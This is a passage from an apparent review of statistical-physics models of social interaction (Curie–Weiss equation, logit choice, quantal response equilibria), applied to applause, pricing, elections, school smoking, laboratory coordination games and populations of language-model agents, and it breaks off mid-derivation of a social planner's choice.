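All three fitted powers are close to −2/3, and the review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) accepts them as consistent with the model. But the small error ranges make the test look stronger than it is. The mobile phone result uses five points, and each fitted height or width has a typical error of 20%. Errors in the widths also make a fitted slope shallower. If independent measurement errors caused a third of the variation in the logarithm of the widths, a true power of −1 would look like −0.67.

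The rescaling causes another difficulty. If the bell curve contained the whole change, its height would be inversely proportional to its width, and the power would be −1 whatever people did. A power of −2/3 means that a peak half as wide contains about 21% less of the change, and the slower periods before and after contain the rest. The result therefore depends on how well the fit separates the peak from these periods.

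The abrupt endings are also hard to interpret. They were shorter than the time the room took to fall silent, so the recordings do not show whether the applause jumped to zero or declined smoothly but very fast. An audience might also stop suddenly because a presenter began to speak. Michard and Bouchaud excluded several noisy or unusual recordings, including one in which the applause died away in two stages. They suggest that a divided audience could cause a two-stage decline, much as the gap in the third row of the table above causes two avalanches.

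A fourth data set, on crime in US states, was not useful because the rise was almost equally sharp everywhere. Michard and Bouchaud concede that no single example is particularly impressive and rely on the agreement between three very different ones. Even a perfect fit would not show that tastes are fixed, since fresh noise leads to the same equation and the same power. Observing avalanches directly, as they recommend, would provide better evidence.

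### Setting a price

Nadal and colleagues added a monopolist who knows the distribution of tastes but not any individual customer's. Each customer buys one unit or nothing, and the product is worth more to everyone when more people buy it. A lower price brings in some buyers directly and others through imitation.

They found that the most profitable price can jump even when demand changes smoothly with price. This becomes possible when βJ exceeds 27/32, or about 0.84, whereas demand itself does not jump until βJ exceeds 1. (They code choices as 1 and 0, which turns these values into 27/8 and 4.)

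Suppose the product is worth $37 more to everyone if everyone buys it than if nobody does, and the standard deviation of tastes is about $18, which corresponds to βJ = 0.925. If the average person would pay $16.70 less than the production cost when nobody else buys, the best price is about $6.20 above cost, and 15% of people buy. If the cost falls by ten cents, the best price is only about $1.80 above cost, and 54% buy, but the seller's profit hardly changes. Demand is very sensitive to price when about half of people buy, and the seller can do almost equally well with a price on either side of this sensitive range.

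With stronger imitation, the most profitable price can be dangerously close to a fold point. Bouchaud's example is a restaurant that people like more when it is full. Suppose everyone values a full restaurant $100 more than an empty one, the spread of tastes is the same, serving people costs nothing, and the average person would pay nothing to eat there alone. The most profitable price is then about $66.70, and 94% of people come. As the owner raises the price to $68.10, attendance falls only to 89%, which gives little warning that any further increase will make it collapse to almost nothing. Attendance then recovers only if the price falls below $31.90.

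### Two kinds of people

Tastes need not have a single peak. Blume and Durlauf examine a population in which half of the people have a bias of +1 and half have a bias of −1, and everyone also has logit noise. The average choice satisfies

m = ½ tanh[β(1 + Jm)] + ½ tanh[β(−1 + Jm)]

They show that this equation can have one, three or five solutions. With J = 2 and β = 2 it has five, in which 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of people choose A. The first, third and fifth are stable. At the even split, 98% of each group use the app they prefer. If everyone had the same tastes and no bias, an even split would be unstable at βJ = 4. Here it is stable because few people are close to indifferent, so a small majority changes few choices. An expected majority above about 75% is enough to win over the other group. Blume and Durlauf state that a population with n kinds of people can have up to 2n + 1 equilibria.

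In *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model*, Korbel, Dahdoul and Thurner (2025) fitted a similar model to 6,357 elections for the US House of Representatives between 1980 and 2020. Each voter follows one party's campaign, whose spending determines the voter's bias. When spending is low or nearly balanced, the model can have two equilibria, and Korbel and colleagues assume that the incumbent then wins. The best fit gives a noise level of 0.922J, just below the critical value, and a critical spending level of about $1.8 million. If both campaigns spend more than this, their followers vote differently and neighbours have little influence.

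This model predicted winners significantly better than the rule that the bigger spender wins, but the improvement was small because incumbents usually spend more. The result is also weak evidence that voters influence one another, because incumbents may win close contests by being better known, and the same rule would then fit best.

### When some people want to differ

Blume and Durlauf also mix conformists, who want to match the majority, with contrarians, who want to differ from it. Suppose that J is 1 for conformists and −1 for contrarians, that everyone has a bias of 0.2 towards A, and that there is almost no noise. If 30% of people are contrarians, the population can settle with either 70% or 30% choosing A. If more than 40% are contrarians, a majority for B is impossible, because it would be too small to outweigh the conformists' bias towards A.

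People may also want to match some acquaintances and differ from others. Suppose Ruth and Omar want to match each other, and so do Omar and Mei, but Ruth and Mei want to differ. Whatever the three choose, at least one pair is disappointed. Physicists call this frustration, and they call a magnet with many such conflicts a spin glass.

Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2023), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, turned a standard model of a spin glass into a game. Each pair of the N agents has a random coupling with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√N, so about half of the couplings reward agreement and half reward disagreement. Agents keep a running average of what each option would have earned them and choose by the logit rule. If they remember many rounds, the resting points of this process satisfy

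mᵢ = tanh(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ)

and are therefore QRE.

If couplings are reciprocal (Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ), the largest eigenvalue of the coupling matrix is close to 2 when N is large. The eigenvalue threshold for networks therefore gives a critical noise level of T = 2, whereas the corresponding magnet has a critical temperature of 1. Above T = 2, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose at random. Below T = 2, the number of equilibria grows exponentially with N. Near zero noise, the number grows roughly as exp(0.2N), which is on the order of 20,000 for 50 agents and several hundred million for 100.

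In simulations without noise, agents with long memories reached an average reward of about 1.40, compared with 1.01 at a typical equilibrium and 1.53 in the best possible arrangement. Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude that agents in such a world must accept solutions that are good enough, as the economist Herbert Simon had argued, because only a planner with full information and enormous computing power could find the best one. No one can predict which agents will do well, either. When the researchers restarted the same game from different initial conditions, the correlation between an agent's rewards in the two runs approached zero as N grew.

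A little noise raises the average reward because it helps agents leave poor equilibria, but it also prevents them from settling permanently. They stay near one arrangement for a long time and then move to a completely different one. These stays become longer as the game continues, a pattern physicists call aging.

Without reciprocity, learning may not settle even temporarily. If Ruth's gain from matching Omar is unrelated to his gain from matching her, and likewise for every other pair, the agents' choice probabilities keep changing chaotically, although the payoffs never change. If one agent's gain is mostly another's loss, the probabilities cycle instead. There is always a QRE in which everyone chooses at random, but agents without noise learn to play it only if the game is strictly zero-sum and their memories are long. Short memories can cause cycles even with reciprocal couplings, much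 as Ruth and Omar kept swapping apps when they revised simultaneously.

A fairly weak common desire to conform can restore order. If everyone also gains J₀ from matching the average choice, then with reciprocal couplings and no noise, a majority forms once J₀ is greater than 1. For 10,000 agents, J₀ = 1 adds only 0.0001 to each coupling, whose typical size is 0.01. These additions matter because they all push in the same direction, while the random parts largely cancel.

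Romero (2026), in *Conviction versus Conformity in a Random-Field Ising Electorate*, combines couplings of both signs with fixed tastes. Some ties between voters reward agreement, while others, which Romero calls antagonistic, reward disagreement. The tastes come from survey-based estimates of how strongly party loyalty affects American voters. For networks of up to 180 voters, Romero calculates the arrangement with the highest potential to find how strong tastes must be, relative to ties, for the two to contribute equally to the potential.

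This strength grows almost in proportion to the average number of ties per voter when 5% of ties are antagonistic, but only roughly as the square root of that number when half are, so four times as many ties then only double it. Antagonistic ties also affect who wins. In dense networks with few antagonistic ties and weak tastes, almost everyone votes for the same side, and in at least 93% of cases it is the side favoured by the sum of all tastes. In networks with many antagonistic ties, that side wins hardly more often than it would by chance.

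Romero assumed the strengths of the ties rather than measuring them, so we cannot tell from these results whether tastes or ties matter more in a real electorate. The results also depend on the assumption that voters reach the arrangement with the highest potential. The agents in Garnier-Brun and colleagues' simulations did not reach it, and voters with many antagonistic ties might not either.

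## Evidence from field data and experiments

Romero had to assume how strongly voters influence each other, and that influence is hard to measure even with good data on individual choices. Researchers can estimate only the products βh and βJ from choices, because doubling every payoff and the noise level leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Field studies therefore usually set β = 1, so the J they report is βJ. That product is enough to tell whether an unbiased population would be past the threshold of βJ = 1. An experimenter who sets the payoffs can also estimate β.

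### Imitation and shared circumstances

Suppose students smoke more in schools where many others smoke. They may be imitating each other, but they may also have parents who smoke, or the shop next to the school may sell cigarettes to children. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski showed that researchers using a linear model may be unable to separate imitation from the effects of a group's characteristics, even if they measure all of those characteristics.

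For example, suppose a student studies for k + cx + dx̄ + Jȳ hours, where x is the education of the student's own parents, x̄ is the average education of all parents at the school and ȳ is the average number of hours studied. Averaging over the school, solving for ȳ and substituting it back gives the student's hours in terms of x and x̄, with a coefficient on x̄ of (d + cJ)/(1 − J). If c = 0.2, this coefficient is 0.2 both when d = 0.2 and J = 0 and when d = 0 and J = 0.5. In the first case the school affects a student only through the education of other students' parents, and in the second only through imitation of other students' hours. Since k can be chosen to make the intercepts equal too, data on hours and education cannot distinguish the two cases.

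Binary choice avoids this problem because the average choice is not a linear function of the group's characteristics. Suppose a characteristic sets βh to 0.1 in one school, 0.2 in a second and 0.4 in a third. Without imitation, the log-odds of choosing +1 double from each school to the next. With βJ = 0.8, the log-odds are about 0.83, 1.33 and 2.03, so they rise less per unit of βh as the social multiplier falls. Brock and Durlauf proved that this curvature is enough to identify both effects if groups differ widely enough and there are no unmeasured differences between them.

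The proof relies on knowing the relationship without imitation. If the first few years of parental education matter more than later ones, the log-odds will flatten out even without imitation. Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, cite later work by Brock and Durlauf that does not need to assume a particular distribution of shocks, but unmeasured circumstances remain a problem. If 20% of students at a school smoke, then m = −0.6 and atanh(m) = −0.69. A bias of −0.69 with no imitation fits this rate exactly, as does a bias of −0.09 with βJ = 1. If every school can have its own unmeasured bias, any value of J fits the data.

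### Estimation with several equilibria

Multiple equilibria can help with identification. If two groups have the same bias and interaction strength but are in different equilibria, subtracting one group's Curie–Weiss equation from the other's gives

βJ = [atanh(m₁) − atanh(m₂)] / (m₁ − m₂)

In the earlier example, with 94% and 9% of people on A, the formula gives the correct βJ of 1.5. But it depends heavily on the two groups having identical circumstances. The slope of atanh is never below 1, so any two different averages give a βJ above 1, even if they differ only because one group is richer.

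Multiple equilibria also complicate estimation. Researchers usually estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. But when there are three equilibria, the same parameters predict three different averages, and the model does not determine which one occurs. A researcher can calculate every equilibrium for each candidate set of parameters and use the one that fits best, but this is slow. Another option is to assume a rule for how groups select an equilibrium, which solves the problem only if the rule is right.

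Bisin and colleagues propose an estimator that needs neither. They first measure the share of smokers in each school and treat it as the share that students expect. With that share fixed, each student's decision is an ordinary logit choice with a single prediction. On artificial data from one population, the full calculation took more than two and a half hours and the two-step method about half a minute.

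In another test, with true values of J between 1 and 3, they gave the rule-based method a rule that wrongly excluded the middle equilibrium. Its typical error in J rose from 0.03 to 0.75, while the two-step method's error was about 0.08. The two-step method's weakness is that it treats the observed share as an equilibrium without checking whether a population could stay at that share.

### Crime in American cities

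Edward Glaeser, Bruce Sacerdote and José Scheinkman's *Crime and Social Interactions* (1996) measures interaction by how much crime rates vary between places. If 100,000 people in a city each independently committed a crime with probability 5%, the crime rate would have a standard deviation of only about 0.07 percentage points. Actual crime rates vary far more than this between cities. The paper explains the excess with a model in which people stand in a line and each either decides independently or copies the person before them. If a share π decide independently, the variance of the crime rate is (2 − π)/π times what it would be without copying, which is 19 times if one person in ten decides independently.

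They found the most interaction in petty crime, a moderate amount in more serious crime and almost none in murder and rape. Unmeasured differences between cities also add variance, so the amount of interaction is uncertain. The ranking of crimes is more informative, because many circumstances that encourage theft should encourage murder too. But some circumstances, such as how many cars people leave on the street, affect only certain crimes.

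This is evidence of interaction but not of a phase transition. Bisin and colleagues point out that the crime study assumes conditions that guarantee a unique equilibrium. Its model resembles the one-dimensional Ising chain, in which random noise always breaks up agreement over long distances.

### Marriage, divorce and suicide in Italy

*Parameter evaluation of a simple mean-field model of social interaction* (Gallo, Barra and Contucci, 2008) fits a version of the Curie–Weiss equation to official Italian statistics on how many marriages were religious, how many divorces were consensual and how many suicides were by hanging. The model has two groups, northern and southern Italy, with separate interaction strengths within and between them.

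Fitting the equation directly is difficult because the equilibria can jump as the parameters change. Gallo and colleagues instead used a method that Joseph Berkson had developed for biological experiments. They applied atanh to each region's average choice in each year, which turns the equation into

atanh(m₁) = h₁ + J₁₁m₁ + J₁₂m₂

with a similar equation for the other region. They then estimated the parameters by ordinary least squares over periods of four years. All the interaction strengths within regions were above 1, and almost all of those between regions were statistically close to zero. They concluded that people imitate their peers and that the populations are in the range where phase transitions occur.

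The method would have produced these results even if people had not imitated each other. It fits atanh(m₁) as a linear function of m₁, and over the small range in which a region's average varies, the atanh curve is almost a straight line with slope 1/(1 − m₁²). The fit therefore returns this slope as the interaction strength within the region. Since m₁ alone already accounts for atanh(m₁), the other region's average adds nothing to the fit. The table shows this for the last period in each data set.

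| Choice and period | Region | Average share | Estimated J | 1/(1 − m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious marriage, 2003–2006 | North | 56% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| | South | 76% | 1.36 | 1.37 |
| Consensual divorce, 2002–2005 | North | 82% | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| | South | 72% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Suicide by hanging, 2004–2007 | North | 36% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| | South | 38% | 1.07 | 1.06 |

If each Italian couple had independently chosen a religious wedding with probability 80%, the yearly shares would still have varied slightly, and the method would have given J ≈ 1.56. An estimate below 1 is practically impossible with this method, so estimates above 1 are not evidence of a phase transition.

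The estimates also imply that both regions are on the edge of a sudden jump in all three kinds of behaviour in every period, because the method imposes βJ(1 − m²) = 1, the condition that holds at a fold point. This is implausible, and Gallo and colleagues themselves remark on how stable the shares are.

### Smoking in American high schools

Bisin and colleagues applied their two-step method to data on 45 high schools, each with at least 400 students, from a national survey of American teenagers in the 1994–95 school year. The survey recorded who was friends with whom, so they could estimate the influence of friends separately from that of the whole school.

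When Bisin and colleagues used the same parameters for every school, they estimated an interaction strength of 0.83 for friends and 0.72 for the school, both with small standard errors. Students with higher grades smoked less, as did those whose fathers lived at home. When the parameters were allowed to vary between schools, the estimates for school-wide influence ranged from about 0 to 8.

A simpler version of the model, with only school-wide influence and two student characteristics (age and grades), had multiple equilibria in 40 of the 41 schools it was applied to.

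| School | Estimated J | Observed smokers | Smokers in each equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 2.67 | 5.9% | 5.9%, 17.2%, 99.8% |
| 56 | 6.50 | 18.7% | 0.2%, 18.4%, 100% |
| 72 | 0.14 | 24.4% | 24.8% |

In 35 of the 40 schools, including school 56, the observed share matched the middle equilibrium. If all of these schools had been in their lowest equilibrium, average smoking would have been 14.3 percentage points lower. In school 56, this change would eliminate almost all smoking. The paper's abstract understates the average reduction when it attributes "about 15 percent" of smoking to equilibrium selection.

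The middle equilibrium is normally unstable when people respond to current behaviour, as Bisin and colleagues mention in a footnote. If the students in school 56 are treated as identical, the mean dynamic multiplies a small departure from 18.4% by about 18 in every round. It seems unlikely that 35 schools could all have stayed so close to such a point.

Policies also have the opposite of their intended effect at the middle equilibrium. A tax on cigarettes lowers the bias towards smoking, so more smokers are needed to balance the lower bias. A school that stayed in this equilibrium would therefore have more smokers after the tax.

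The estimates also imply that most students would smoke if they ignored each other. Removing all interaction raised predicted smoking by about 70 percentage points on average, which Bisin and colleagues present as a surprising sign that social interaction can reduce smoking. For school 56, the equation requires a bias of about 3.4 towards smoking. That bias alone would lead 99.9% of students to smoke, but a very strong wish to match a non-smoking majority outweighs it.

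A simpler explanation is that the estimates attribute the effects of shared circumstances to imitation. The model allows J and the effects of age and grades to vary between schools but uses the same intercept for all schools. If cigarettes are easier to buy near one school, the difference can only show up in J or in the effects of age or grades. Bisin and colleagues explicitly set aside unmeasured circumstances, and they acknowledge that some of the apparent school-wide influence may reflect local wealth. They add that, in preliminary work, allowing for students' choice of friends did not reduce the estimates by much. The influence of friends may well be real, but the evidence for multiple equilibria comes from the school-wide estimates, which are less reliable.

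The smoking study, too, assumes the Curie–Weiss equation and then calculates what it implies. A direct test would look for an effect that the equation predicts and shared circumstances do not. For example, researchers could track smoking rates as the price of cigarettes rises and later returns to its old level. Michard and Bouchaud's comparison of collective shifts is closer to such a test, though other explanations could also fit their data.

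### Costly coordination in the laboratory

Laboratory experimenters can set payoffs and assign people to groups at random, so shared circumstances are much less of a problem. Goeree and Holt used this control to change the cost of mistakes without changing the game's Nash equilibria.

In the main experiment, pairs of students in Virginia played the lowest-effort game. Each player chose an effort from 110 to 170 and received the lower of the two efforts in cents, minus c cents per unit of their own effort. A player who expects their partner to choose 140 should also choose 140, whether c is low or high.

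With c = 0.25, however, choosing 150 instead of 140 costs Ruth 2.5 cents and choosing 130 costs her 7.5 cents, so upward mistakes cost her less. With c = 0.75 the two costs are reversed. Logit choice therefore predicts that effort will drift up when c = 0.25 and down when c = 0.75. Theories in which people imitate others or respond perfectly to the last round predict no difference between the two cases.

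Goeree and Holt ran three sessions at each cost, with ten students per session and a new random partner in each of ten rounds. Average effort started near the middle of the range in all six sessions, but by the fifth round it was clearly higher at the low cost. In the last three rounds, it was 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. The logit equilibrium predicts 154 and 126 with a single noise level of 7.4 cents, which Goeree and Holt estimated from these same rounds.

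They then used the same noise level to predict behaviour in groups of three. In some groups the payoff depended on the lowest effort, as before, and in others it depended on the median.

| Game | Cost per unit | Logit prediction | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, lowest effort | 0.1 | 154 | near the maximum of 170 |
| Three players, lowest effort | 0.5 | 129 | close to 129 |
| Three players, median effort | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
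| Three players, median effort | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Three players, median effort | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The predictions were in the right order, but behaviour was more extreme than predicted at the lowest and highest costs. Noise did not generally fade with experience. In two additional sessions of 20 rounds, average effort stopped changing after six or seven rounds, well short of either limit.

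These predictions also partly answer Haile and colleagues' objection that QRE with unrestricted shocks can fit any behaviour. Goeree and Holt restricted the shocks to the logit form and fixed a single noise level before predicting the five new games, so their predictions could have failed in all of them. The objection is stronger for field studies, where allowing each group an unmeasured bias gives the researcher a similar freedom to fit any behaviour.

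The experiment does not test for a phase transition, because the logit equilibrium of the lowest-effort game is unique at every noise level. Yet the sessions differed more than one would expect with a unique equilibrium. In the three high-cost sessions, average effort ended at 112, 131 and 135. Effort in the session that ended at 112 was already low at the start, and Goeree and Holt suspect that its players became more pessimistic about each other.

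An earlier experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil gives stronger evidence of dependence on the past. Players' payoffs depended on the group's median choice, with a penalty that grew with the square of a player's distance from it. According to Goeree and Holt, the median never changed in any of the twelve sessions, so the first round determined the final outcome. We would expect this in a game with several stable equilibria and little noise. The experimenters did not vary the noise, so the results do not show the critical noise level.

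### Whether costly mistakes are rarer

Under logit choice, the log-odds of a mistake should fall linearly with the payoff lost by making it, whereas all mistakes are equally likely under the simpler rule that Kandori, Mailath, Rob and Young used.

Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax compared these possibilities in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (2016), an experiment in which people coordinated with their neighbours on a network. About 96% of decisions were best responses to the neighbours' previous choices. Deviations were rarer when they meant a larger loss of payoff, which contradicts the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely and supports the main idea of logit choice. But some people deviated more often than others, and their reactions to their own recent payoffs suggest trial and error.

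When people differ in precision, a single logit curve can fit the population badly even if each person follows the logit rule exactly. Suppose that 90% of people have precision β = 4 and 10% have β = 0.5. On average, they make a mistake that lowers their payoff by 1 about 5.4% of the time and one that lowers it by 2 about 2.7% of the time. If everyone had the same precision and made the smaller mistake equally often, they would make the larger one only 0.3% of the time. The 10% with β = 0.5 make almost all of the larger mistakes.

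Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary studied a larger population whose members preferred different options, in *An experimental investigation of stochastic adjustment dynamics* (2016). Most of their subjects also chose best responses to the current state of the population. Mistakes depended on the payoff from the best response, but not on the payoff from the mistake itself. Under logit choice, both payoffs should matter equally, since only their difference enters the formula. The two experiments are therefore clearer evidence that noise depends on payoffs than that it follows the logit formula.

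The exact formula for choice probabilities matters most for predicting how long a population stays in an equilibrium. Leaving the equilibrium takes many mistakes that lower players' payoffs, so small errors in the estimated probability of each mistake compound and can change the prediction enormously.

### Populations of language models

Researchers can measure a language model's response curve directly by describing the same situation to it hundreds of times, changing only how many others hold each opinion. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, did this with ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

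Their simulated agents revise one at a time, as in logit dynamics. The prompt gives an agent a list of all the others and their opinions and asks which opinion it wants to support. The opinions are meaningless letters, "k" and "z". For groups of 50, the probability of choosing the first opinion was approximately

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. It corresponds to βJ here, since the agents have no stated payoffs that would separate precision from the desire to conform. The curve is a measurement of behaviour, and nothing in it shows that the models maximize anything.

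When the average stops changing, this curve gives the Curie–Weiss equation with no bias. The bias is absent partly because the researchers randomly swapped the two labels between steps. With "yes" and "no" as labels, the models chose "yes" so often that the tanh curve no longer fitted, even with the swapping.

The majority force weakened in larger groups for most models. De Marzo and colleagues estimated a critical group size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tried. They compare these sizes with the roughly 200 relationships a person is thought to be able to maintain. The comparison is loose because nobody measured a majority force for people in the same task.

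These critical sizes also differ from the critical point of the Curie–Weiss equation because De Marzo and colleagues were looking for unanimity, which is harder to reach than a majority. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent dissents with a probability of about exp(−2β), so a group of N has about N × exp(−2β) dissenters. This number falls to one at β = ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. At β = 2, a group of 1,000 would settle into a very stable majority of about 98%, with around 20 agents dissenting at any time.

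In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with the original prompt on six models: Opus-4.8, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-chat, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The tanh curve again described the responses. Opus-4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even small majorities almost without error in groups of every size. DeepSeek-chat's majority force was about 1.9 regardless of group size, while the majority force of the other three models declined as group size increased.

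Itkin defines the critical size as the group size at which the majority force falls to 1, which gives about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.3-70B. This difference in definition explains part of the gap between 80 and 900 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-chat has no critical size by Itkin's definition. At a majority force of 1.9, about 97% of agents would agree in a group of any size, but the limit would be about 45 agents by De Marzo and colleagues' definition. Itkin concedes that the measurement overestimates the majority force in small groups.

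Itkin and De Marzo and colleagues disagree about why the majority force declines as groups grow. Itkin attributes the decline to difficulty in reading long lists, since GPT-4o's majority force no longer declined when the prompt also stated how many agents held each opinion. De Marzo and colleagues had found no comparable decline in simple counting tasks and concluded that the social setting of the prompt was the cause. One of Itkin's checks seems to support them, because GPT-4o did about equally well at every group size when asked only which opinion was more common. GPT-4o may identify the majority in a long list less reliably when the prompt asks for its own opinion.

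A language model's preference for certain words creates the same problem as shared circumstances do in field data. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a model on a square lattice, where each saw the "yes" or "no" of its four neighbours and chose its own answer. The paper estimates bias and neighbour influence separately for llama3.1:8b, phi4-mini:3.8b and mistral:7b. Bias was much stronger than neighbour influence in all three. At the lowest temperature, llama3.1:8b had a bias of about 2.8 towards one answer and an influence of 0.35 per neighbour. The fitted curve predicts that it would keep its preferred answer 94% of the time even if all four neighbours gave the other one.

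Temperature here is the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. As De Nobili raised it, agreement fell and the groups' fluctuations peaked, as they would near a phase transition. For phi4-mini:3.8b, the peak grew with lattice size as a power of 1.75 ± 0.13, which matches the exact value of 7/4 for the two-dimensional Ising model. But neighbours had almost no influence on this model. De Nobili concludes that the match is a coincidence and that agreement disappeared because the bias weakened quickly with temperature. A matching exponent is therefore not enough to infer imitation.

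*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) examines how population size affects the choice between two words in groups of Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies the Ising and Potts models to debates and uses the same threshold of βJ = 1.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used measured responses to predict the behavior of a whole network. Their agents, all running mistral:7b, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. The number of accounts mattered as well as the fraction. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared the post with a probability between 20% and 94%,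 depending on the post. A curve that depends only on the average choice, like the one in the Curie–Weiss equation, cannot represent this.

A mean-field calculation that included the number of contacts predicted how far posts spread in networks of 1,000 agents, including the sudden jumps. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights went from 1.6% of agents to about 73%, while three other posts spread only gradually as the initial share increased. Calculations that ignored the number of contacts often put the jump in the wrong place. The accurate predictions are less surprising than they would be with people, because these agents have no memory and respond only to what the prompt contains. Sharing is also irreversible in this experiment, so the experiment tests how a majority forms but not whether it would last if the conditions that produced it were reversed.

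*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) did find such persistence, as a group's consensus was much harder to remove than to establish. An agent's probability of adopting a claim again followed an S-shaped curve as more of its peers endorsed it. The curve's threshold depended on the claim's plausibility, its source's reliability and the agent's disposition.

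## What economists and physicists took from each other

In *The statistical description of polarization phenomena in society* (1971), the physicist Wolfgang Weidlich compared polarized opinions with a polarized magnet. In his model, people switch between two opinions at rates that depend on the current majority. When noise is low enough, one opinion prevails even if nobody favoured it to begin with. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2012) traces the equation for the average opinion back to this work. Weidlich applied the magnet's mathematics to opinions, but he assumed the switching rates and did not explain what people gained by agreeing.

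Three years later, the mathematician Hans Föllmer used the Ising model to study markets in *Random economies with many interacting agents*. Economists had assumed that random differences in preferences cancel out in a large market, which makes prices predictable. Föllmer let each person's preferences depend on those of their neighbours and showed that the differences need not cancel if this dependence is strong enough.

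Serge Galam, Yuval Gefen and Yonathan Shapir proposed a field called sociophysics in a 1982 paper about strikes. Each worker in their model either works or strikes, as a spin points up or down, and is under pressure to do what the others do. The model was mostly a translation of the physicists' model of a magnet. The field grew slowly. Mullick and Sen searched the Scopus database for "sociophysics" in June 2025 and found 443 publications.

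Economists changed more of what they borrowed. Konno and Ioannides credit Lawrence Blume with recognizing that a Gibbs distribution can result from logit choice. In Blume's model, players revise their choices to get higher payoffs, so the game's potential takes the place of a magnet's energy. Blume also asked how to choose among several Nash equilibria, a question physicists did not have.

In a model they first circulated in 1995, Brock and Durlauf adopted the mean-field equation but had people respond to what they expect others to do. A year later, Durlauf pointed out in *Statistical Mechanics Approaches to Socioeconomic Behavior* that such models closely resemble the ones econometricians use for individual choices, so researchers might be able to estimate them from data.

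Physicists usually start from the probability that a spin points up given its neighbours, whereas economists derive the corresponding probability from a person's aims, beliefs and options. Durlauf (1999), in *How Can Statistical Mechanics Contribute to Social Science?*, explained why starting from payoffs matters. If a city taxes app A, a record of how often people have copied their neighbours is not enough to predict their response. In a model with payoffs, the tax lowers h by half its amount, and the new equilibrium can be calculated from the new h.

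Durlauf also applied the model, at least as a metaphor, to an American political argument over why poor communities had high rates of crime and drug use. Liberals tended to point to the lack of other routes to success, and conservatives to a culture that reinforced harmful behaviour. In the model, both explanations can be true at once, because a harmful norm can sustain itself only where private incentives against it are weak.

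Bouchaud's review takes the economists' payoffs and logit rule back into physics and combines them with lasting differences in taste. It also adds the exponentially long time that a large population can spend in the worse equilibrium, which he finds missing from Brock and Durlauf's paper. If a subsidy for everyone would be too small to work, he suggests subsidizing a new technology heavily in a few places, from which it could spread to the neighbours. On Blume's noiseless grid, adoption would spread from a small patch to the whole population only if h were greater than J/2, so this policy also needs either a considerably better technology or some noise.

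Borrowing the mean-field method sometimes led to mistakes. In one model of the Marseille fish market, buyers favour sellers they have bought from before, and a mean-field calculation predicted that loyalty would appear suddenly once this habit was strong enough. Bouchaud points out that a buyer's successive purchases resemble a one-dimensional chain of spins, which has no phase transition if memory fades exponentially. A buyer may therefore stay with one seller for a very long time, but there is no threshold at which loyalty becomes permanent.

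### Which equilibrium is better

Brock and Durlauf compared expected payoffs to determine which equilibrium leaves people better off. This can't be determined from the Curie–Weiss equation alone, and physicists have no reason to ask whether a magnet is better off pointing up or down.

Write x for h + Jm, so that A has a payoff of x and B a payoff of −x before the shocks. If x rises slightly, everyone on A gains that amount and everyone on B loses it. (The few people who switch were almost indifferent, so switching hardly affects their payoff.) The average payoff therefore rises at a rate of P(A) − P(B), which is tanh(βx). Adding up these changes from x = 0 gives an expected payoff, apart from a constant, of

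V = T ln cosh[β(h + Jm)]

In equilibrium, m = tanh[β(h + Jm)], so V also equals −(T/2) ln(1 − m²). The expected payoff is therefore higher when the majority is larger, whichever app the majority uses. If h is positive, the majority is larger in the A equilibrium than in the B equilibrium, so the A equilibrium is better. If h is zero, the two are equally good.

The table gives expected payoffs for βJ = 1.5 and h = 0.05J, relative to an even split with no bias. The last column uses the version with a quadratic penalty for deviating, which subtracts Jm²/2 from V.

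| Share choosing A | Matching brings a gain | Deviating brings a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.51J | 0.12J |
| 42% | 0.01J | 0.00J |
| 9% | 0.37J | 0.03J |

The equilibria rank in the same order in both columns, and the unstable one in the middle is the worst. But the gain when a B majority becomes an A majority is 0.14J in the first version and 0.09J in the second.

These figures are averages over people's shocks. If the shocks are redrawn each time, everyone has the same prospects and agrees on the ranking. If they are lasting tastes, someone who strongly prefers B may be better off when most people use B, even though the average person is not.

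### What a social planner would choose

The best equilibrium may still be worse than what people could achieve together. When Ruth moves from B to A, her own payoff changes by 2(h + Jm), excluding random shocks. If people gain from matching others, her move also raises the payoff to A's users and lowers the payoff to B's users. She ignores this effect on others, which totals 2Jm.

Brock and Durlauf therefore compared the equilibria with the choice of a social planner who decides for everyone. Suppose the planner knows all the shocks and wants the highest average payoff. With an average choice of m, the best the planner can achieve is

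hm + Jm² + T × S(m)

The last term is the most that the shocks can contribute when the planner gives each app to the people it suits best. This expression has Jm² where free utility has Jm²/2, because both people in a matching pair benefit, whereas the potential counts each pair once. Setting its derivative to zero gives

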